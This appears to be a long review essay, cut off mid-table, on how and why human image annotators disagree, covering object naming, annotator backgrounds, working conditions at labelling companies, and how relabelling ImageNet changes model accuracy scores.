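People can disagree in more ways when they have no list to choose from. Psychologists using simple drawings have found that most people give the same name. *Object Naming in Language and Vision* (Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda, 2020) describes a much larger study using ordinary photographs. For its dataset, ManyNames, 841 Mechanical Turk workers looked at photographs with a red box around one object and typed the first name that came to mind. Each of about 25,000 objects received 36 names.

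In older psychological data, 83% of people called a drawing of a cake "cake". In ManyNames, 53% used that name for one photograph of a cake, and the rest said "food", "bread", "burger", "dessert" and other names. Across all of ManyNames, the most common name for an object accounted for 75% of the answers. Objects had 5.7 different names on average, or 2.9 counting only names that at least two people gave.

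Silberer and colleagues also report an entropy score, which uses the full spread of answers. If $p_i$ is the share of people who gave name i, the score is

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

The H statistic measures how much people vary in naming the same picture. It is 0 when everyone gives the same name and 1 when people split evenly between two names. The average was 0.9 for the photographs in the ManyNames dataset, against 0.55 for a standard set of drawings. Each drawing shows a typical example of its category with nothing else in view, while photographs often show atypical examples in cluttered scenes.

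Agreement depended heavily on the kind of object. The most common name made up 94.5% of the answers for animals and plants, but only 59.0% for people. Most people just say "dog" for a dog, although it is also a pet and an animal. A woman on a ski slope is a woman, a person and a skier, and there is no particular reason to prefer one of these names.

Some of this variety came from people naming different things. A box around a table with food on it also contains the food. In a follow-up, *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming*, Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues (2020) asked 255 workers to check the names. For each picture, three workers judged whether each name suited the object in the box and whether it referred to the same object as the most common name. Removing the names that failed cut the average from 2.9 names per object to 2.2 and raised the top name's share from 75% to 80%. When the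 object was a person, the share rose from 59% to 65%. So about a quarter of the apparent variety was noise, and the rest was different words for the same thing.

Image captions vary in a similar way, though most collections have too few per image to measure it well. Silberer and colleagues compared ManyNames with Flickr30k, in which each photograph has five captions by different people. Objects in Flickr30k are mentioned 2.3 times on average, and 30% have more than one name. In another collection, where one player described an object so that a second player could find it, 70% of objects had more than one name, with 2.8 descriptions per object. In ManyNames, with about 35 names per object, the figure is 90%. Many objects that seem to have a single name in a dataset may just have been described by too few people.

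Captions also differ because people look at different parts of a scene. *VEGAS* (2026) recorded where people looked as well as what they wrote. The further apart two people's gaze was, the less similar their captions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so gaze would account for about 5% of the variation in caption similarity in a simple linear model. Captions from Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, were close to the average of the human captions and covered only a small part of their range. Replacing ten human captions with ten from the same model, using a generic prompt, would probably lose most of the differences between people.

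### Why the answers differ

Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, tried to count the reasons people answer the same question about an image differently. They started with 44,955 questions, each answered by ten people who did not all give the same answer. Two thirds of the questions came from blind people who had photographed something with a phone and wanted to know, for example, what was in a bottle. Crowd workers wrote the others to stump a "smart robot". Five new workers looked at each set of answers and ticked every reason that applied from a list of nine. A reason counted if at least two of the five ticked it.

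Most questions had three or more reasons for disagreement, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. One odd answer out of ten was enough to bring a question into the study. The percentages therefore measure how often each reason comes up when people disagree, not how many answers it changes. ManyNames gives a second set of estimates, counted by answer. Silberer and colleagues compared the names people typed with the object's existing label in the source collection, and used WordNet to work out how the variants were related to that label.

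Disagreement caused by synonyms, such as "round" and "circular" for the same table, matters mainly to programmers. Synonyms came up in about 70% of the questions that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied. In ManyNames, only 1.1% of the variant answers were synonyms according to WordNet, but WordNet's synonym groups are narrow and miss looser pairs such as "robe" and "dress".

Answers also differed in level of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing", in about 70% of the questions. In ManyNames, 27.7% of the variant answers were broader than the original label ("clothing" for a jacket) and 3.8% were narrower ("parka"). A hierarchy of categories can handle these cases because both answers are correct and one category includes the other.

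Differences in point of view are harder to handle. "Toast" and "dessert" can both be right for one plate of food, and neither is a kind of the other. *OmniEye* gives the clearest example, from an informal session in which reviewers compared two body-camera recordings. Reviewers thinking about tactics said the recordings had nothing in common, while those thinking about procedure and liability grouped them as traffic stops in which the driver at first refused to get out. I see no reason to call either group mistaken.

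Nobody has a good estimate of how common this is. In ManyNames, 58.3% of the variant answers had no recorded WordNet relation to the original label, but that figure also includes loose synonyms and answers that named the wrong object.

People sometimes disagree because the picture or the instruction is unclear. Poor image quality was a reason for 23.8% of the disagreements over blind people's photographs, which are often blurred or badly framed, and for 2.6% in the other collection. Kim and colleagues dropped the 289 of their 3,782 clips (7.6%) that left most annotators unsure of their choice, often because the action happened out of view. The most common reason for disagreement that Bhattacharya and colleagues found, at 81.3%, was a question with more than one valid reading, such as "What is this?" about a photograph of several objects. In ManyNames, 7% of all answers named something other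 than the object the box was meant to mark.

Plain mistakes are rarer. In ManyNames, three people typed "dog" for a polar bear, and recognition errors like this made up about 4% of the distinct names. Careless or junk answers were a reason for only 1.1% of the disagreements that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied, so filtering out bad workers would leave nearly all of the disagreement in place.

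People disagree more about harder material. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, collected 10,668 image-label pairs from a contest in which people looked for labels that a machine had got wrong. Nineteen annotators judged whether each label applied, and 14 more checked most of the pairs a second time. For 38.5% of the pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" reached 66% of the votes. In a typical problem, annotators who see a painting of a bird have to decide whether "bird" means the animal or anything that depicts one. The 38.5% figure is a poor guide to disagreement about ordinary photographs, because the contest rewarded difficult cases.

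### What happens when annotators see a suggested label

The workers who checked Kinetics and ImageNet only had to confirm a label that somebody else had proposed. In September 2026, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* measured how much proposing a label affects the answer. In the paper's usual procedure, an annotator saw a box around an object and a question such as "Is the object in the box a cup?", and either agreed or picked another class. For the comparison, 11 other annotators labelled the same objects with no class proposed and with all the classes in mixed order. The comparison covered 1,000 objects from each of three datasets, and 1,000 from each group of classes in a fourth, COCO. The table gives the average share of annotators who chose the proposed class.

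| Objects | With proposal | Without proposal | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 90.2% | 73.4% | +16.8 |
| COCO, accessories | 91.4% | 77.2% | +14.2 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 91.5% | 84.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 88.8% | 82.7% | +6.1 |
| COCO, animals | 82.9% | 78.4% | +4.5 |
| COCO, people | 87.6% | 88.3% | −0.7 |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 86.8% | 88.6% | −1.8 |

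The proposal had a strong effect on kitchen items, but the researchers detected no effect for people or for KITTI. They suggest that the effect depends on how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are. This explanation fits the people in COCO better than KITTI, where cars and vans are easy to confuse. The annotators without a proposal also saw the classes in mixed order, so the proposal was not the only difference between the groups. Their answers are not necessarily right either, because annotators can make mistakes when picking from a list.

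Leaving out the proposal roughly doubled the time per answer, so the researchers looked for a correction instead. For kitchen items, they multiplied the proposed class's share by 0.3 and rescaled all the shares to add up to 1. A share of 90% becomes 73%, while 100% stays the same. This cut the average excess from 16.8 points to 7.2. The published evidence here includes no such comparison for Kinetics or ImageNet, but high agreement on a proposed label probably overstates how many people would have come up with it.

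### Who the describers were

Nearly all of these results come from crowd workers, students or professional annotators answering quickly in English. The ManyNames workers lived in five English-speaking countries, and Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited only in the United States. Parrish and colleagues included annotators from India and Canada, and reported that annotators' backgrounds affected their answers.

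Speakers of different languages can name different things in the same picture. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023) describes a Mandarin version of ManyNames that reuses some of its pictures. For one picture, some English speakers had typed "ball", which was not the object in the box. No Mandarin speaker did, and they answered "acrobatics" instead.

The clips are also short. Charades videos average 30 seconds, and each kitchen clip shows one action. The body-camera recordings suggest that people may disagree more about longer events, but this evidence is weak because it comes from only two annotators and an informal session.

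ManyNames let each worker name a given object only once, which kept the answers independent. The data therefore cannot separate differences between people from variation within one person, who might type "cake" one day and "dessert" the next. Adding more workers would not solve this.

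## Whether labels depend on who the annotators are

Two people may label a photograph differently for reasons unrelated to where they come from, so researchers compare groups of annotators and check whether the groups differ by more than chance would produce. Other researchers spend weeks inside annotation companies, watching how people arrive at a label. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes both lines of work, one on the diversity of annotators and one on their working conditions. Their findings are hard to reconcile. The comparisons usually find some difference between groups, while much of the fieldwork suggests that a paid annotator's own view rarely reaches the dataset, because the client has already decided what counts as correct.

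An annotator's background could affect what they notice in a picture, which word they choose for it, or what they conclude about the people in it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

### What people mention

Speakers of neighbouring languages tend to mention the same things in a picture, but the tendency is weak. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2024) used 3,600 photographs from around the world, with captions in 31 languages. Software translated the captions into English, picked out the nouns and matched them to WordNet categories. The researchers checked by hand which of 25 broad kinds of thing, such as animals, food and sky, each photograph showed. They calculated how often the captions in each language mentioned the things shown.

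Both Indonesian captions for a photograph of Balinese dancers mention dancers, but only one of the three Dutch captions does. Another Dutch caption mentions two people in costume, and the third mentions only the costume.

Across all the photographs, captions in two languages differed more in what they mentioned when the languages were further apart on the map (a correlation of 0.34) or more distantly related (0.26). Both correlations were statistically significant, but in a simple linear model geography would account for only about 12% of the differences between pairs of languages. Berger and Ponti found no correlation with a measure based on the sounds that languages use (−0.01).

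Captions in different languages were most alike in which things they mentioned most often. On average, captions mentioned an animal 69% of the time when the photograph contained one, food 67% of the time and a person 66% of the time, but jewellery only 7% of the time. The languages differed most in how often captions mentioned the background. For the sky, the standard deviation across languages was 10.9 percentage points, so captions in a language one standard deviation above the average mention a visible sky about 22 points more often than captions in a language one standard deviation below it.

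Older laboratory studies had similar results. Berger and Ponti cite a 2001 experiment in which Japanese viewers said more than American viewers about the surroundings when describing animated underwater scenes. A later study found a stronger difference in adults than in children, which suggests that people learn it. Pictures can also affect what people notice. In a 2006 experiment, Americans paid more attention to the surroundings after looking at photographs taken in Japan, which contained more objects.

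Berger and Ponti point out that only two people per language captioned the 3,600 photographs, so frequent mentions of the sky in one language may just reflect one person's habit. The pattern across 31 languages is more trustworthy than the figure for any one of them. For English and Japanese, they therefore used much larger collections, with about 120,000 photographs and five captions per photograph in each language, and found that the Japanese captions mention clothing far more often. Two separate projects collected those captions, so differences in the instructions could explain part of the gap.

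A person who leaves the sky out of a caption may still have seen it. Workers in any country would presumably say yes if asked whether the photograph contains sky. Differences in what people mention therefore matter more for image-text models, which learn from captions, than for classifiers that learn from yes-or-no checks.

Where the annotators come from is a separate question from where the pictures come from, though the two are easy to confuse. *Perception of Visual Content* (Pratama, Fan and Demartini, 2025) used 1,886 photographs from Dollar Street, which documents homes at different incomes in some 50 countries. Three Mechanical Turk workers typed between five and ten tags for each photograph. The researchers compared the tags with captions from BLIP, a 2022 model, and with the output of an object detector. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the tags scored 0.69 against the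 captions and 0.49 against the detected objects. People and software tended to agree more about European homes, which the researchers suspect were more familiar to both.

They also trained classifiers to guess the continent from the words alone. On a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the classifiers got 0.35 with the human tags and 0.41 with the model's captions. Random guessing among four equally common continents would give about 0.25. The captions worked better for pictures of people washing their hands (0.50 against 0.41), and the human tags worked slightly better for washing clothes (0.43 against 0.40).

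So descriptions of a home carry some information about where it is. The study doesn't show whether the descriptions also depend on where the describer lives, because Pratama and colleagues did not compare the workers with one another. To do that, they would have needed workers in, say, Kenya and Germany to describe the same kitchen.

### The words people choose

Berger and Ponti's method translates every caption into English before counting, which removes most differences in wording. The level of detail survives translation, and it was similar across the languages. Captioners generally preferred categories of intermediate detail, as Rosch's theory of basic-level categories predicts.

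The dancers are a partial exception, because naming them takes knowledge. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), which compares Dutch, English and German captions, borrows a distinction from art history between describing what is visible and giving a more specific description informed by the cultural context. "Two people in costume" is the first kind of description and "Balinese dancers" is the second. One of the Dutch captioners used the more specific name, so what an individual knows matters as well as the country they live in.

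None of these studies asked people from different cultures to name the same activity. Berger and Ponti counted nouns, the Mandarin version of ManyNames collected names of objects, and the 2017 comparison covered features such as negation and caption specificity. A direct test would be to show the same clips to people in several countries and ask them what is happening. If a clip showed someone pressing their palms together and bowing, some viewers might say "greeting" and others "praying". Without such a test, claims about how culture affects the naming of actions have to rest on results for objects, and the work on kitchen verbs suggests that verbs behave differently from nouns.

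### Judgements about people

Differences between groups of annotators are easier to find when the image doesn't show the answer. In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) asked 98 people to estimate strangers' incomes from their faces. The raters came in equal numbers from seven ethnic groups, and half were women and half men. The 56 portraits showed people who had stated their own ethnicity and sex. Each rater saw 14 portraits, rated each person's income on a scale from low to high, and answered questions about how warm, competent, high in status and competitive the person seemed.

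The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after excluding the variation due to the other factors. Effects in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Rating | Rater's ethnicity | Rater's sex | Ethnicity of person shown | Sex of person shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.14 | (0.02) | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Competence | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
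| Status | 0.18 | (0.01) | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Competition | (0.10) | (0.02) | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Warmth | (0.07) | (0.04) | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The reported effect sizes overstate how much the ratings depended on the rater's ethnicity. If 98 people were split into seven groups at random, partial eta squared would still average about 0.07, so the figure for warmth is what chance alone would produce. A standard correction for this reduces the figure to about 0.08 for income, 0.12 for status and 0.18 for competence. The income result was only just significant (p = 0.04), and with five ratings tested, one such result could easily be due to chance. The evidence for an effect on competence is much stronger.

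The rater's sex made almost no difference. There was also little sign that raters treated portraits of their own ethnic group differently from the way other raters did. The study detected an interaction between the ethnicity of the rater and that of the person portrayed only for competition, and only barely. With 14 raters in each group, it could have missed a modest interaction.

The person in the portrait affected every rating. Raters differed in how high they placed people in general, but they tended to share stereotypes about which faces looked richer. Haliburton and colleagues conclude that diverse annotators would not remove bias from a task like this.

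Judgements about culture and emotion also vary, but the comparisons provide less evidence about images or about groups. For *CulturalFrames* (2025), annotators rated how well AI-generated pictures matched prompts such as families sharing a fish meal on Good Friday in Brazil. One annotator objected that Brazilians don't eat fish that way. In a few cases, annotators found different faults in the same picture, and sometimes those who noticed the same fault gave different scores.

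*CULEMO* (2025) compared emotion labels across countries for text descriptions of 400 events. At least five native speakers from each country labelled each event, and the majority label became that country's label. The labels from India diverged from the rest. But majority votes of five are noisy. If 60% of people in each of two countries would choose "fear" for an event and 40% "anger", the countries' majority labels would differ about 43% of the time, even with no cultural difference. A country whose annotators were less consistent would look like an outlier for the same reason.

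### Drawing boxes around cars

Haliburton and colleagues then tried a task that should leave little room for stereotypes. They gave 210 Mechanical Turk workers, 30 from each of the seven ethnic groups, ten street photographs with five objects in each. The workers drew a box around every cyclist, pedestrian and vehicle, and the researchers measured how much the workers' boxes overlapped with the dataset's own.

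Ethnicity affected the overlap (partial eta squared 0.08, p = 0.01) and a score that also counts missed and mislabelled objects (0.11). Correcting for chance as before reduces these effect sizes to about 0.05 and 0.09. Sex had no significant effect. People had also drawn the dataset's boxes, so the researchers repeated the analysis seven times, each time using the boxes of one randomly chosen worker from a different group as the standard. Their conclusions stayed the same.

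The cause of the difference is unclear. The analysis included only ethnicity and sex, so it cannot rule out differences in screens, experience, English proficiency or country of residence. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) lists pay and the imbalance of power between workers and requesters among the things that affect how well people annotate, and these can also vary between groups. Haliburton and colleagues warn against concluding that some ethnic groups are better annotators.

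The platform's usual mix of workers was very different from the balanced sample. Of the people who answered the screening survey, 64% were White and 2.4% South East Asian. A developer who posted the same job without quotas would therefore learn little about most groups. If different groups labelled the training and test images, the model could also appear less accurate than it is.

### Why a group average says little about one annotator

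A real average difference between groups can help little in predicting what one person will do. In the income task, the rater's ethnicity accounted for 14% of the variation between raters' average estimates before correction, and the rest was between raters of the same ethnicity. Knowing a rater's ethnicity would reduce the typical error in guessing their average by about 7%, or about 4% with the corrected figure. The gain would be smaller for a single portrait, because each rater's average covers 14 portraits, which smooths out the variation in individual answers.

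If two groups' average ratings differ by half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect, a random member of the higher-rating group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 64% of the time.

One annotator from a country may not represent that country's point of view, because people in the same group can disagree a great deal, as the studies of free naming found. According to *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), people who commission data work often hold "naive or unchallenged notions" of who the workers are and what they can do. Hiring several annotators from each group would at least show how much its members disagree.

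### Inside two annotation companies

Nobody overruled the raters in these experiments, but commercial annotators usually have a client, a manager and a quality checker, each of whom can change a label. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that annotate images. The company in Buenos Aires had about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and mostly paid them per picture. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and engineers at a computer vision firm in Berlin.

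In one project, the Sofia annotators outlined damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client, whose software offered a fixed list of car parts. The company's founder, whom the researchers call Eva, explained the instructions in English, and a project manager called Ali translated them into Arabic. When the outlines were inconsistent, Ali called the annotators into the office to go through the work. Eva described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

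Another client wanted labels for the sex, age and ethnicity of people in what looked like private phone pictures. Its email listed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The annotators came from the Middle East, which was not on the list. The researchers kept asking how anyone could assign such labels from a photograph. The question puzzled Ali, who said everything was clear and none of the annotators had asked about this project.

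The Buenos Aires team had the more unusual job of inventing the categories. They were counting vehicles in video from a petrol station as a trial for a possible client. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, added pick-ups and SUVs, and wondered whether an ambulance needed its own category. They worried most about not knowing what the client expected. Nati, the quality analyst, said the team tried to see the task from the client's point of view and guess what the client would value.

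Miceli and colleagues argue that annotators' personal views matter less than most research on bias assumes, because clients impose their categories on workers, who come to see them as natural. In the companies they studied, annotators took doubts to a superior, who took them to the client if necessary, and seldom settled questions among themselves. Managers defined quality as doing what the client expected. One annotator, Elisabeth, recalled being certain of an interpretation until the client rejected it, then deciding that the client had been right all along. The companies kept no record of who had decided what, which is one reason Miceli and colleagues call for better documentation.

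Miceli and colleagues have shown that clients made the final decisions about labels. It is harder to show that the clients' categories replaced views that the annotators would otherwise have acted on. In most cases the annotators agreed with the labels and called them self-evident. The researchers take this as a sign that the annotators had absorbed the client's way of seeing, but people will also call a car door a car door without any pressure. The theory would fit whether the annotators objected or agreed, so their agreement is weak evidence for it.

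### Instructions that don't fit the workers

Workers in Venezuela gave clearer examples of categories that clashed with their own. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) analysed 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three online platforms in Venezuela and at an Argentine company. ("Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for the rules, habits and objects that together keep a way of doing things in place.)

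One task asked workers to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. Many of the Latin American workers said this scheme made no sense to them, because it follows how people in the United States talk about race. In other instructions, "foreign language" meant any language except English, and every example of a "mail truck" belonged to the United States Postal Service. *Wisdom for the Crowd* (2021), an earlier account by the same researchers, mentions instructions for self-driving cars that list signs and animals from North American roads.

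The instructions could also leave out cases the client had not thought of. One document told workers to label anyone sitting on the ground as a pedestrian, and a later update added a separate label for people lying on benches or the ground. Another task sorted faces into male, female and other, but "other" meant the box contained no face.

Language caused some of the problems. The platforms gave instructions in English or in faulty automatic translations, and most of the workers knew little English. A worker called Yolima made most of her mistakes with showers, taps and laundry sinks, because the platform's names for parts of the bathroom didn't match her own. At the Argentine company, a client's request for vehicle names in "neutral Spanish" led to long discussions about which words the client would consider neutral.

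Two features of the work kept these differences out of the data. The software usually offered a menu of categories and no way to add one. The platforms also scored each worker's accuracy by repeating items to check for consistent answers, inserting items with known answers, and treating the most common answer among workers as correct.

Scoring workers by whether they agree with others penalises unusual but reasonable answers. Suppose that 70% of workers would call a fixture a shower, 30% would call it a tap, and the platform compares each answer with those of two other workers. Someone who says "tap" will be outvoted by the other two 49% of the time, and someone who says "shower" only 9% of the time. The worker who says "tap" will therefore have a far worse accuracy score, even if both are equally careful.

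Workers with low scores could lose access to the task, and sometimes the pay they had already earned. The Venezuelan workers made about $20 a week on average, when by their account the national minimum wage was around $1 a month. They wrote each other guides in Spanish on how to give the answers the platform expected. High agreement in such a dataset may partly reflect how well the guides worked. This kind of management is still common enough that GIZ, the German development agency, devoted a report to it, *Engineered precarities* (2026), which draws on more than 35 expert interviews.

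Filtering workers by approval rate may also have affected the group comparisons. Pratama and colleagues accepted only workers with a 98% approval rate over at least 5,000 tasks, and the box-drawing study required 90% over at least 100 tasks. Requesters decide whether to approve work, so these requirements had already excluded some people who see things differently from requesters. Differences between groups in the general population could be larger than those the studies measured.

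### Where the worker's own view gets through

Other fieldwork finds that workers' perspectives shape the data. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collected and labelled images involving human identity, such as demographic categories and clothing. They conclude that workers bring their own positionality to both jobs, and that this leads to social biases when the client's instructions don't address it. They add that clients and others also influence the data through their own positionality.

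Part of the disagreement with Miceli and colleagues disappears when we consider the stages of the work separately. Neither side disputes that clients usually write the list of categories, but workers have more influence over the collection of images. Some of the Venezuelan workers photographed themselves and their relatives for pay, and the Argentine workers supplied pictures of their own and their families' identity documents, so their faces entered the data regardless of what the client thought.

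Workers also have influence when a category comes without a definition. The client in Sofia put "Latino" on the list, but an annotator from the Middle East decided who looked Latino. The same client asked the annotator to come up with five keywords for each picture. Miceli and colleagues present the fieldwork at that company as a case of imposition, but it also contains a good example of what Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker describe.

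Workers can also influence the labels by turning a job down, since whoever takes it instead may label the data differently. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), some workers say they refuse tasks that go against their morals. The Venezuelan workers could seldom afford to refuse. One of them, Carolina, said the platform offered so few jobs in Venezuela that she took whatever paid.

The two accounts do conflict over what happens to a worker's interpretation once it is made. Miceli and Posada describe a worker called Gonzalo who had to decide which social media posts were hateful. The instructions gave only basic examples, so Gonzalo had to interpret the rest, and the requesters marked the answers wrong if they disagreed. Where there were checks, they removed Gonzalo's own view. Whether workers' positions or clients' wishes dominate a finished dataset depends on how many of its labels were checked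 against the client's answer, and none of these studies reports that.

Miceli's two studies also differ from each other, as the Sofia annotators found racial labels obvious while many of the Latin American workers found them senseless. This could be because the American categories classified the Latin Americans themselves in a way they didn't recognise. It could also come from how the researchers found their interviewees. In Sofia, the company's founder proposed them, several spoke limited English, and a colleague sometimes translated. The Venezuelan workers came from Facebook and Discord groups where workers trade advice and warnings, and from those workers' contacts. People recommended by their boss may be slower to complain, and people in workers' groups may have more complaints than most.

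### What interviews can and cannot count

Gonzalo's interview is enough to show that a requester can overrule an annotator who understands the context better, but not what share of labels this affects, because the researchers did not choose their interviewees or projects at random. Miceli and colleagues chose the three projects they describe for their relevance to the research questions. Of the 210 instruction documents, 152 came from a single platform for self-driving cars, so a count of the problems in them would mostly describe one kind of client.

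The studies also overlap. The Argentine company in *The Data-Production Dispositif* appears to be the one in Buenos Aires from the 2020 study, and both studies use some of the same interview material, including Eva's remarks about consistency. The second study adds the platforms and the documents, but it does not independently confirm the first study's findings from the companies.

Other interview studies have similar limits. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, most of whom worked on images and video for the car industry. For *Label from Somewhere* (2026), which concerns a language-model task, interviewers asked crowd workers whether they had thought about how their gender, ethnicity or experiences might shape their answers. The question is reasonable, but it also suggests the idea to them.

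An experiment could measure the client control that the interviews describe. Researchers would give the same photographs to several groups of annotators. Some people in each group would get only a list of categories, while others would also get definitions, examples, accuracy scores and a penalty for low scores. If clients control labels as firmly as Miceli and colleagues believe, the groups should differ less under the stricter conditions. The raters who judged incomes from faces worked under conditions close to the looser ones, and their ethnicity had at most a modest effect on their estimates.

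## What changes when existing datasets are labelled again

To see how much a model's score depends on the labels, researchers can score its answers on the same pictures against both the old and the new labels. One ImageNet photograph is labelled "pier", but a team in Prague that looked at it again found a suspension bridge and a cliff, and no pier. Under the new labels, the answer "suspension bridge" becomes right and "pier" becomes wrong. The change in a model's accuracy is the share of pictures where its answer becomes right minus the share where it becomes wrong. Since the model and the pictures stay the same, any change comes from the labels or the scoring rule.

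Most of this work concerns 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet challenge, 50 for each of its 1,000 categories. Researchers keep these photographs out of training and use them to score models. Each photograph has a single label.

### The relabelling of 2020

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, suspected that newer models were getting better at predicting the old labels without getting much better at recognising objects. They used six image models to propose labels, an average of 7.4 per photograph. If every model agreed with the old label, they kept it without human review, which left 24,889 photographs to check. Five people checked each of these, answering yes, no or maybe to each of up to eight proposed labels on screen. Seeing the labels together matters, because "passenger car" can look like a fair label until "school bus" appears next to it.

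The researchers combined the answers using a statistical method that estimates how often each person makes mistakes. They kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and dropped the other 3,163 photographs, which had no label left. They count a model as right if its top answer matches any of a photograph's labels.

Among the weaker half of the models Beyer and colleagues tested, each point gained on the old labels came with a gain of 0.86 of a point on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. They attribute this to categories that usually appear together. A photograph labelled "desktop computer" nearly always shows a monitor and a keyboard too, and both are ImageNet categories. A model that picked at random among the correct answers would match the old label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude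 that these models had learned which of the correct answers is usually the old label. Part of the advantage may come from picking the main object, since a person asked to do that would probably also beat a random pick.

### ReImageNet

In August 2026 the Prague team published new labels for all 50,000 photographs as ReImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained seven annotators and gave them related categories in groups. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its pictures and wrote a working definition of each category, because the category names often did not fit the pictures. "Tiger cat", for example, covered tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

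The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to any of the 1,000 categories. Their software used one model to suggest boxes and another to suggest the 20 most likely categories. They discussed hard cases in a group chat, and the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same pictures to check their consistency. The team corrected one snake's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

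About 12% of the old labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs (33.3%) need more than one label. For example, one labelled "barbershop" also contains a television, a typewriter keyboard, a vase and a clock. Only 57% of the photographs have a single correct label that matches the old one.

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on both sets of labels, leaving out the photographs with no valid category. The multimodal language models answered freely, and software matched each answer to the nearest category name. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the models in per cent. Its last column covers the 2,763 photographs whose single correct label differs from the old one.

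| Model | Type | Old labels | New labels | Change (points) | Where the old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5 | 77.6 | +5.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0 | 77.0 | +6.1 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5 | 74.9 | +5.4 | 45.9 |
| SigLIP | Image-text model | 84.9 | 87.9 | +3.0 | 43.7 |
| DINOv3 | Compares pictures with labelled ImageNet examples | 86.5 | 87.7 | +1.2 | 35.9 |
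| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.1 | 88.2 | +1.2 | 36.7 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 89.8 | 90.5 | +0.7 | 36.3 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3 | 91.4 | +0.05 | 35.6 |

After relabelling, the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7, so wrong and missing labels account for roughly a quarter of the original gap. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and the gap may be smaller for those.

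### Why models trained on the old labels gain least

An earlier study by the same group makes it possible to count the pictures that moved in each direction. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 625 of the 1,000 categories, leaving out most wild animals, and reported how often each model was right under both sets of labels. From this we can work out the rest:

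| Model | Right under both | Right only under the new labels | Right only under the old labels | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 9.6% | 3.6% | +6.0 |
| EVA-02 | 84.4% | 5.7% | 5.8% | −0.1 |

So EVA-02's score was stable only because its gains and losses cancelled out. More than a tenth of its answers switched between right and wrong under the new labels. EVA-02 learned from training pictures that had gone through the same labelling process as the test pictures, so it had probably learned some of the same mistakes and habits, which counted as correct under the old labels. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had far fewer such answers that could become wrong under the new labels.

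A simpler explanation, that EVA-02 had less room to improve because it already scored 90%, is probably part of the reason but cannot be all of it. Kisel and colleagues tested two models that scored almost the same on the old labels, a large version of the image-text model SigLIP 2 (84.1%) and a version of DINOv3 (84.2%). DINOv3 learns to process images without labels, but here it named each picture after the most similar pictures in ImageNet's labelled training set. It gained 1.4 points under the new labels, while SigLIP 2 gained 3.0.

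The difference was larger for the weasel family. An expert had relabelled four categories (weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret), and nearly all the "black-footed ferrets" were pet ferrets. On the 159 photographs that Kisel and colleagues used, only 70% of the old labels were correct. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64% to 84% and EVA-02's from 74% to 81%, which put GPT-4o ahead. The sample is small, but a specialist made these labels, so they probably deserve more trust than a generalist's.

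The two Prague studies treat photographs with no valid category differently. In the March study, Kisel and colleagues counted any answer to these photographs, 4.3% of the total, as correct. This most helps models that the old labels often marked wrong, so some of the study's gains are too large. Qwen3-VL gained 7.9 points in the March study and 6.1 in ReImageNet, although the difference in categories may also explain some of the gap.

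### How the rules affect the error rate

The number of photographs found to need several labels depends heavily on the researchers' method. Volkov and colleagues compare their figure with those of Beyer and colleagues and three other teams, led by Vaishaal Shankar, Dimitris Tsipras and Curtis Northcutt.

| Team | Year | Photographs | Share needing several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt | 2021 | 5,440 | 11.0% |
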